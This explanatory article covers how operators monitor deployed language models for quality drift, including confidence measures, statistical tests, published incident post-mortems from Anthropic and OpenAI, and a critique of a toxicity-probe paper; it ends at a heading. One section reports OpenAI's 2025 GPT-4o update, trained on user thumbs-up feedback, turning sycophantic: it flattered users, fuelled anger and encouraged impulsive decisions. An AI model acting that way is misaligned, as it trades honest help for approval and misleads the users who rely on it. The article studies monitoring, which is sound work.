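# Monitoring deployed language models for shifts beyond scalar confidence scores

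## What is monitored and what a confidence score measures

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies use these models to answer customers, summarise records and write code. Monitoring means collecting measurements from a released model while people use it, to find out whether it still works. The operator, who does the monitoring, may run the model on its own machines or pay a provider for access through an interface called an API.

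Operators would most like to know what share of a model's responses are correct, but this is the hardest measurement to get. They monitor substitutes instead, most often a scalar reading, which is a single number per response that expresses how certain the model is. It takes little compute and is available immediately. Researchers have not settled whether this number changes when the model, its inputs or its behaviour change, or whether combining several signals or examining the network's internal computations works any better. Most of the experiments are 2026 preprints on small open models, and their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

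### Missing labels

Before release, developers test a model on questions whose answers they already know. A label is a known answer or a judgment of whether a response was correct. After release, the questions come from users and have no labels. Sometimes a label becomes available later. For example, a hospital can check a prediction that a patient will return within thirty days once that period has passed. But a chatbot's reading of a rental contract may never get a label, because the user leaves without reporting whether it was right.

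*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and non-academic sources, 15 of which report missing labels as an obstacle. It also notes that acting on a prediction can prevent anyone from learning the correct label. If a bank blocks a payment because a model flagged it as fraud, nobody finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. Another literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), makes a similar point about medicine, where a system's recommendation may change the outcome that would later be used to judge it.

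Operators can approximate labels or pay for them. The same review describes a system by Coombs and colleagues for medical imaging, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and software compares them with the imaging model's predictions. Clinical administrators inspect the cases where the two disagree. But the extracted diagnoses can be wrong too, so the operator has two systems to check.

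Expert verdicts avoid that problem, but a test can require thousands of them. The testing procedure in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) needed 3,045 true labels on average in one set of experiments on chat sessions, at a tolerance of 0.1. The number fell to 896 when an automatic labeller did part of the work and audits against true labels corrected for its errors, though the procedure then had to go through more sessions. This testing takes place before release, when the tester can keep the model fixed, whereas a deployed model may change again before the labels are ready.

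Without labels, ordinary software monitoring can miss the problem. Naveed and colleagues describe systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls. The software doesn't crash, so no error message appears. Engineers call this a silent failure.

### NIST on detecting drift

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these difficulties. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants in all. The survey divides monitoring into six categories. The closest to answer quality is functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended.

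Under that heading they list detecting performance degradation and drift as a barrier, or known obstacle, along with the lack of good labelled data and the overhead of monitoring a system over long periods. They also list as a gap, or issue that has received too little attention, the lack of baselines for normal performance and of thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review by operators.

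Rao and colleagues' passage on drift is short, and much of it consists of questions from workshop participants. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when operators act quickly on what the monitors report. Someone also asked whether continuous monitoring really means checking continuously. Rao and colleagues recommend no detection method, and their literature search ended in June 2025, before the recent experiments on language models.

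Rao and colleagues say their findings are particularly relevant to frontier generative AI, but the paper they quote on detecting drift explicitly excludes language models. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), is a position paper on clinical prediction models. Dolin and colleagues consider monitoring unsolved even for those simpler systems. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release.

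Evidence for existing tools is also limited. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and nine report one in live production. Most of the material on generative AI comes from vendors' websites. This would have made it hard for NIST to recommend a method.

### Three kinds of change

Dolin and colleagues do supply a vocabulary. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer, $p_0$ for probabilities in the period when the operator calibrated the system and $p_1$ for probabilities now. Covariate shift means

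$$p_1(x)\neq p_0(x),\qquad p_1(y\mid x)=p_0(y\mid x).$$

In covariate shift, people ask different questions, but the right answer to each question stays the same. In concept drift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, stays the same while the distribution of correct answers for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$, changes. Dolin and colleagues add label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes but the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before, as when flu becomes more common in winter. An operator usually sees label shift as a change in the inputs.

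The model in this scheme is a fixed function, which suits a hospital that installed one classifier and never changed it. But a provider of a hosted language model can replace the weights, alter the sampling settings or introduce a bug into the serving software without changing the product name. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists other components that can change: the retrieval system that fetches documents for the prompt, the tools the model can call, and the policy that governs refusals.

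Several kinds of change can affect a service that answers tax questions. Users may begin to ask about cryptocurrency, which changes the inputs. The provider may switch to a smaller model, which changes the answers to the same questions. Parliament may also change a tax rate, in which case the model gives the same answers to the same questions with the same confidence, but some of those answers are now wrong.

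The tax-rate case shows a limit of every monitor that works without outside information. If neither the input distribution nor the model changes, the distribution of anything computed from them stays the same, including the text, the token probabilities and the network's internal activations. Adding more such signals therefore does not help. Detecting the change requires outside information, such as a label, a complaint or the new tax schedule. Yet Naveed and colleagues found that concept drift was the least monitored property, with two sources out of 94, while drift in inputs and predictions was among the most monitored.

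### Five scalar readings

At each position $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, the model computes a probability $p_t(v)$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$, given the prompt and the tokens already written. A sampling procedure then picks one token, $y_t$.

The maximum token probability at a position is

$$m_t=\max_{v\in V}p_t(v).$$

For a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, the value at that letter can serve as the confidence score. For longer text, the operator has to combine many values into one, for instance by taking their average or minimum.

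Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log|V|$, when all tokens are equally likely. It often falls as the maximum probability rises, but two distributions with the same maximum probability can have different entropies. If one token has probability 0.6 and a second has 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). If the 0.4 is instead split evenly among three tokens, the maximum probability is still 0.6, but the entropy is 1.11.

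The mean log-probability uses only the tokens that ended up in the response:

$$\bar{\ell}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t).$$

Values closer to zero mean more certainty. Dividing by $T$ keeps a long response from scoring low merely because it is long, but it also dilutes the effect of a single uncertain token, which may be the one the user cares about. For example, in a 100-token answer, 99 tokens might have probability 0.99 and one, a digit in a date, might have 0.1. Converting the average back to a probability, $e^{\bar{\ell}}$, gives 0.97, compared with 0.99 if the digit were as certain as the rest.

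All three readings require token probabilities. An API may not return these, or may return them only for the few most likely tokens, in which case the operator has to approximate the entropy.

Two other readings need only text. For confidence stated in words, the operator asks the model to add a percentage to its answer and divides by 100. That percentage is itself generated text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to agree with the token probabilities. For agreement between repeated samples, the operator sends the same prompt $K$ times, collects answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$, and computes the share that match the most common one:

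$$A=\max_a\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k=a].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so eight matching answers out of ten give 0.8. This takes $K$ times as much compute as a single answer, and the operator needs a rule for when differently worded answers match.

None of the five measures whether an answer is true. Token probabilities describe which text is likely to come next. A model with two good phrasings for a correct answer splits its probability between them, which lowers its score, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten. Xie distinguishes confidence, which comes from the model, from validity, which is a property of the procedure. A procedure is valid if its uncertainty statements hold under the conditions in which the system now runs.

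### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called a hidden state or activation. The model turns the last of these vectors into the token probabilities $p_t$, and a scalar reading reduces them to one number. Hidden states can therefore carry information that the reading lacks.

A probe is a small classifier that tries to extract it. In the simplest kind, a researcher collects responses with labels and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

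$$\hat{c}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

comes out high for correct responses and low for wrong ones. Here $h$ is a hidden state and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is a single number again, drawn from an earlier point in the computation.

A probe is trained on old labels, and the relation it learns between hidden states and correctness may not hold after the model or its inputs change. It also requires access to the model's internals, which API customers normally lack. Xie would therefore base monitoring on observable prompts, responses and feedback, and treat internal representations as an optional refinement.

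### Judging one response, testing a stream

An operator can put any of these readings to two uses, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

One use of a confidence score is to judge a single response. The system shows the response to the user if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* includes a method of this kind, in which an uncertainty score determines whether to accept an automatic label for each item or collect a true one. The method used more true labels on average (3,297) than the baseline that used only true labels (3,045).

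Researchers grade scores for this purpose in two ways. A score $c$ has good calibration if, among responses with score $q$, a share $q$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid c=q)=q.$$

A common summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ responses into bins by score and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

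AUROC measures ranking instead. Draw one correct and one incorrect response at random, with scores $c^+$ and $c^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=P(c^+>c^-)+\tfrac12P(c^+=c^-).$$

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. A score can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score ruins good calibration but doesn't change AUROC. A system that is right 80% of the time and assigns 0.80 to every response has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its score is useless for identifying wrong answers.

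The other use is to test whether a stream of responses has changed. Xie describes this as moving from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" Averaging over many responses reduces noise, so small effects become detectable. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their mean falls by 0.02. That fall would be undetectable in one reply, but when comparing two periods of 400 independent replies each, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.007, so the fall is nearly three standard errors.

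Dolin and colleagues split monitoring into two hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis of the distribution test is that the data distribution has not changed, $p_0=p_1$. The null hypothesis of the performance test is that a metric $M$, such as accuracy, has dropped by no more than a tolerance $\delta$, so $M_0-M_1\le\delta$. An operator can run the distribution test on unlabeled inputs or confidence scores, but normally needs labels for the performance test. Using the distribution test to judge performance assumes, often without stating it, that the two tests would agree.

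For a stream that never ends, Xie defines an alarm time

$$\tau=\inf\{t\ge 1: W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)>b\},$$

the first moment at which a statistic $W_t$, computed from the monitored scores $Z_1$ to $Z_t$, exceeds a limit $b$. If the system changed at time $\kappa$, the detection delay is $\tau-\kappa$. The false-alarm rate is how often the monitor fires when nothing has changed. Lowering $b$ shortens the delay and raises the false-alarm rate. A daily check with a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 18 alarms a year on a perfectly stable system, and engineers who keep receiving such alarms stop reading them.

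These calculations depend on the observations being independent, which Dolin and colleagues assume within each period. Xie considers a related assumption, exchangeability (that the order of the data does not matter), hard to justify for language models, because users adapt to earlier replies and tool results feed into later prompts. Four hundred replies from forty long conversations usually contain less information than four hundred from separate users, so a test that treats them as independent will tend to raise too many false alarms.

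### Three weeks of replies

An invented example shows what a confidence score can and cannot measure. A service sends 100 replies a week, each with a score. Week A is the reference.

| | Week A | Week B | Week C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | all 0.80 | 50 at 0.95, 50 at 0.65 | all 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Correct replies | 80 | unknown | 60 |

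A dashboard that plots mean confidence shows a flat line across the three weeks. A t-test between weeks A and B finds a difference of exactly zero, and so does the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, because half of week B's scores lie above week A's and half below. But the spread has changed a great deal, and tests of the whole distribution detect that. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here the gap is 0.5, and for two samples of 100, a gap above roughly 0.19 is significant at the 5% level. Part of the trouble with scalar monitoring therefore comes only from averaging, and a better statistic on the same scores fixes that part.

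The operator still could not tell from an alarm in week B whether quality has fallen. If the scores are well calibrated, the expected number of correct replies is 0.95 × 50 + 0.65 × 50 = 80, the same as before. The same scores could arise because users brought a mixture of easier and harder questions, or because the model became overconfident on half of them, with 30 of the 50 high-scoring replies correct.

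In week C, accuracy has dropped by 20 percentage points, but each score is identical to its counterpart in week A, so no mean, variance, quantile or distribution test on the scores can distinguish the two weeks. The calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.20, but computing it requires labels. This is an extreme case of the general result that nobody can identify accuracy from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

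With enough labels, the operator can tell whether accuracy has fallen. If all 100 replies are labelled in both weeks, the fall from 80 to 60 correct is about three standard errors. If only 20 are labelled each week, the operator would expect to see 16 correct and then 12, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six, by the usual normal approximation.

The other checks that could help in week C depend on the cause. If a tax rate changed, the questions, replies and hidden states all look as they did in week A, so the operator needs labels or news of the change. If the provider replaced the model, the new model's confidence scores may happen to match the old one's while its wording, reply length or internal activations differ. A joint test of several signals could detect those differences.

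## Quality drops at Anthropic and OpenAI that ordinary checks missed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hold the weights of their models, run the serving software and could record token probabilities for every reply. Yet both have released changes that made their products worse and relied on users' complaints to find out. As early as 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks.

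The dates below come from the companies' own post-mortems: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

| Change | Product | In effect | Published share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New GPT-4o weights | ChatGPT | 24 to 29 April 2025 | none |
| Misrouted requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | from 5 August 2025; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
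| Corrupted output | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | none |
| Faulty token selection | Claude Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025 (Opus 3: 12 September) | none |
| Lower reasoning effort | Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | none |
| Lost reasoning history | Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | none |
| Word limits in the prompt | Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | none |

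These cases are weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because nobody writes a post-mortem about a drop they didn't notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 verifiable AI incidents as silent, but those incidents had also become public.

### Faults in the serving software

The three faults of August and September 2025 were in the software and servers that run Claude. Anthropic serves the model on three kinds of chip, through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so two identical requests may run on different chips and platforms.

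On 5 August the routing software began sending some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available machines, sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the worst hour came two days later.

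The share of requests misrouted understates how many people were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If just 1% of requests are misrouted at random, a user who sends 36 of them has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The real errors also clustered because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore got one bad reply after another while others saw nothing wrong. An earlier status notice, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, had mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests.

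The second fault began with a misconfiguration on 25 August. Servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.

The third problem arose in how Claude picks tokens. Before each pick, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The calculation runs across many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different answers about which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had seen this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler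 bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic was using benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics at the time. Engineers also did spot checks and released each change to a small group first. The company blames noisy evaluations and says Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which would leave a benchmark score nearly unchanged. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults appeared. Complaints started in early August, but at first Anthropic could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not investigate until late August.

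Anthropic acted faster on Opus 4.1. According to a notice quoted by Willison, the model was degraded for 56.5 hours, until a rollback on 28 August. Those dates match the corrupted-output fault, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days.

Afterwards Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, switched to an exact routine for finding the top tokens, and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. That last step matters most for the routing fault, because a test sent straight to a healthy server will pass no matter how many live requests go elsewhere.

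OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its programming tool. Users complained that it had got worse around the launch of a new model in mid-September 2025, but the team's own usage and headline metrics showed no immediate sign of a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team then trained models to relate hourly user retention to the software version, server cluster, hardware, time of day and other features. Together with separate evaluations of each hardware type, this pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. This is one of the few public examples of a provider searching many signals together for a drop in quality. However, retention is a crude measure of quality because people also leave over prices or outages, and Tibo claims only "some support" from that analysis.

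The Codex team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may produce so that its output fits a required format. The bug created token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large fault that explained all the complaints.

### Changes to the product around the model

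In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's API and serving software worked correctly. The trouble came from what Claude Code sent to the model.

One change, to Claude Code's effort setting, was deliberate. This setting controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen, and it announced the change in the product. Users soon said Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old one after 34 days.

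On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, so Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. These checks missed the bug, which occurred only in sessions that had gone idle. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

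The last change added two sentences to the system prompt, the instructions a product places before the user's text. They asked the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. After the release, engineers deleted lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic does not say how many tasks that evaluation included, but a drop this small is easy to miss. With 500 tasks and a pass rate near 80%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

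*Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026), a trade-press report from InfoQ, provides the fullest outside evidence. It describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the post-mortem, but it does not confirm everything in her audit. InfoQ also states that Anthropic's internal evaluations caught none of the three problems. That claim is too strong for the effort setting, because Anthropic had measured slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and accepted it in exchange for speed.

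Anthropic now promises to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, to roll out gradually any change that might reduce intelligence, and to have more staff use the public build. Even with these measures, it still relies a good deal on users' complaints, which depend on somebody watching the output. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive work but may surface only several tasks later in an automated pipeline.

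### An update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's weights and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the post-mortem does not give the share of traffic affected. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, though not all of them would have used this model.

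OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the company ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety evaluations and an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. The offline results looked good and the test group seemed to like the model. But no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The model had just been trained to earn some of this same kind of feedback, so a favourable result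 was likely whether or not its replies had become more useful.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the user data looked good. By Sunday 27 April the behaviour was clearly wrong, and the company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling the model "too sycophantic and annoying". OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even small updates.

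A milder change in conversational style took much longer to trace. In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company did not find this alarming, and looked for the cause only after goblins appeared even more often in responses from a later model, GPT-5.4.

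Breaking the counts down by setting pointed to the source. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as everything else. The reward signal for that personality had favoured creature words, and the habit had spread to responses without it. By then OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too. Counting a word needs no labels and takes almost no computation, but it requires someone to suspect that word first.

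### Whether confidence scores would have helped

Neither company published token probabilities, entropies or other confidence data from these incidents, so outsiders cannot determine whether a scalar confidence score would have changed. They can still use the mechanisms behind the incidents to reason about where it might have.

The corrupted output is hard to detect from a faulty server's own log-probabilities because the server can be confident in a wrong word. Suppose it gives a Thai word a probability of 0.9 in the middle of an English reply. The logged value is about −0.1, which looks normal. Log-probabilities reveal the error only if the operator has a healthy server score the same text. If that server gives the word a probability of one in a million, its log-probability is −13.8. The mean over a 100-token reply would fall by only about 0.14, but the minimum would stand out. A check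 for unexpected characters, which Anthropic chose, finds the Thai word with less computation but would not find a wrong digit.

Whether logged probabilities reveal the token-selection fault depends on which measure is used. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the sampler wrongly drops the first, the maximum probability is still 0.90 and the entropy still 0.39, because both describe the distribution before sampling. The log-probability of the chosen token, however, is −3.0, compared with an average of −0.39 when the sampler works. If the software rescales the two remaining tokens to 0.5 each before logging, the logged value is −0.69 and most of this difference disappears. Anthropic also found that the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, so adding code to record probabilities might have changed it too.

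Misrouting could have raised or lowered the model's confidence, and nobody can predict which without knowing how the long-context servers degraded the answers. Suppose it lowered confidence on misrouted requests by 0.1, equal to one standard deviation between replies. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average over all traffic falls by only 0.0008. Detecting that at three standard errors takes about 280,000 independent replies in each of two periods. Anthropic has enough traffic for this, but an ordinary change in what people ask could easily shift the average by more. If 16% are misrouted, about 700 replies in each period would be enough. It would be better to compare similar requests across groups of servers, where the full difference of 0.1 would show in about 20 replies from each group.

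In the Claude Code incidents, the model computed its probabilities correctly from the input it received. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning may become less certain of its next step, or it may repeat an edit with complete confidence. Cache misses and the amount of reasoning kept between turns were more directly connected to the fault. Deleting the reasoning caused prompt-cache misses, which Anthropic believes explain why users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A monitor that tracked both measurements might have raised an alarm within days, although Anthropic has not published the data needed to test this.

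Confidence scores would probably have been least useful for the GPT-4o update. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that receive high rewards, and here agreeable responses did, so the model's confidence may have been at least as high for flattery as for its earlier answers. Even a clear shift in confidence would have shown only that the new weights behaved differently from the old ones, which OpenAI already knew. A developer whose application used the model through an unannounced update would have learned something from such a shift, and outsiders do track endpoints for that reason. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy directly. It had research under way on related problems but had not yet made it part of its launch checks.

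## A toxicity classifier that stays confident as it fails

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published confidence data from its incidents, but one small experiment recorded a classifier's confidence as it failed. In the March 2026 preprint *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and then distorted its inputs step by step. The classifier ended up no better than guessing, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They conclude that monitoring average confidence will not reliably detect such a failure.

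The classifier is a probe. Its input, called an embedding in the paper, is the hidden state of a comment's last token, so updating the language model changes that input.

### The experiment

The comments came from Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. Sahoo and colleagues drew 10,000 of them, half toxic and half not, and kept 2,000 for testing. Two small open models supplied the embeddings: a base version of Qwen with 0.6 billion parameters, and a version with 4 billion parameters that its developer had trained to follow instructions. They rescaled each embedding $z$ to length 1, standardised its coordinates and fitted a logistic regression. With the standardising step absorbed into the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, the score is $s=w\cdot z+b$ and the probability of toxicity is $\sigma(s)$. The classifier labels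 a comment toxic if $s$ is positive. Its confidence is the probability of whichever label it chose:

$$c=\max\{\sigma(s),\,1-\sigma(s)\}=\sigma(|s|).$$

With two classes, this number can never be lower than 0.5.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated a model update by distorting the test embeddings while keeping the classifier fixed. They increased the distortion, written $a$ here, from 0 to 0.15 in up to eight steps, and to 0.25 in a separate sweep.

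The classifier had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 on the original embeddings. Distortion below 0.01 reduced the AUROC by less than 5%. At a distortion of 0.028 it was 0.4975, and it stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 as the distortion grew to 0.10. Accuracy fell to 51.7%. The classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8.

### How noise produces confident errors

Suppose a toxic comment has a score of 2, so the classifier is 88% confident that it is toxic. If noise in the embedding changes the score by −4, the new score is −2, and the classifier is 88% confident that the comment is harmless. The confidence stays the same because it depends only on the score's distance from zero.

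More generally, let the noise $\varepsilon$ add an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation $a$ to each coordinate. The new score is $s'=s+w\cdot\varepsilon$, and the added term has mean zero and standard deviation $v=a\lVert w\rVert$. Then

$$P(\text{sign flips})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|s|}{v}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[s'^2]=s^2+v^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the noise grows, the chance of a flip approaches one half and the label becomes a coin toss. The average squared score doesn't shrink at all. It grows, so very strong noise makes the classifier more confident. Training fitted the weights to the original embeddings, and the formula contains no term for how unusual a new embedding is.

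Sahoo and colleagues describe this mechanism in an appendix. The mechanism is sound, but their numbers don't support the collapse they report. They assume a typical score of 1 and calculate that at $a=0.02$ the squared score is 2.79 times the variance of the noise. They treat a ratio near 3 as the point where classification falls to chance. By the formula above, a ratio of 2.79 flips only about 5% of the labels, which would lower an accuracy of 80% to about 77%.

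A collapse to chance needs much more noise than that. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a useful conversion. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(d'/\sqrt2),$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within a class. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.47, and an AUROC of 0.52 to a $d'$ of 0.07. To get from one to the other, noise has to make the scores about 20 times as spread out. Most of them would then lie far from zero, and mean confidence would rise above 0.9. The published figure is 0.73. One of the paper's own plots has confidence on wrong predictions approaching 1.0, as the noise account predicts, but that is hard to combine with a mean of 0.73. If the 48.3% of comments that the classifier gets wrong have a confidence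 near 1 and the others have at least 0.5, the mean is at least 0.74.

### The size of the distortion

Sahoo and colleagues describe a distortion of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1°. The formula in their appendix gives something much larger. It adds a random number of standard deviation 0.02 to every one of 896 coordinates, and together these form a vector of length

$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\approx 0.02\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60.$$

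A random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the noise turns the embedding by $\arctan(0.60)$, or about 31°. If a vector of length 1 spreads evenly over 896 coordinates, each is about 0.033 in size, and noise of 0.02 is more than half of that. Standardising can increase the effect of the noise. Tsatsos notes that hidden states contain a few coordinates with very large values, so the rest average less than 0.033. If one of these normally varies by 0.005, the noise is four times its normal variation.

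The 1° figure is right for another of the paper's three distortions. The paper uses the same symbol for all three, but it stands for very different amounts of change.

| Distortion | What happens to each embedding | Turn at 0.02 | Turn at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | each coordinate gets its own random number | 31° | 77° |
| Directional | every embedding gets the same small vector | 1.1° | 8.5° |
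| Subspace | the embedding mixes with a randomly rotated copy of itself | 1.8° | 13.5° |

(The angles are approximate and follow from the paper's formulas for 896 dimensions.) Yet at maximum distortion, all three reduce the reported AUROC to nearly the same level, between 0.46 and 0.52. The subspace version lowers it slightly more than the Gaussian one, even though it moves the embeddings far less.

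The directional result is the hardest to explain. If every embedding receives the same vector $av$, every score changes by the same amount:

$$s'=w\cdot(z+av)+b=s+a\,(w\cdot v).$$

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and adding a constant doesn't change that order. Rescaling to length 1 afterwards changes it slightly because the lengths vary between comments, but at 0.02 they typically differ by less than 0.1%. The AUROC should therefore have stayed close to 0.85–0.90.

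Adding a constant to every score can, however, lower accuracy. For example, if four comments have scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and only the last two are toxic, a shift of 5 turns the scores into 3, 4, 6 and 7. The classifier then labels all four toxic with more than 95% confidence and is right half the time, although it still ranks them perfectly. A shift like this could explain an accuracy near 50%, but an operator would notice it, because the share of comments flagged as toxic would double, and could fix it by moving the threshold.

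The paper does not explain why the AUROC collapsed as well. Even if the code, contrary to the description, drew a new direction for each comment, the disturbance to the scores would be about 30 times smaller than under Gaussian noise. Getting similar results from such different distortions suggests a common cause in the processing, perhaps a step that treated distorted embeddings differently from the originals. But a processing error should also have affected the results below 0.01, where the reported losses were small. Sahoo and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check for an error by rerunning it.

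### Figures that disagree

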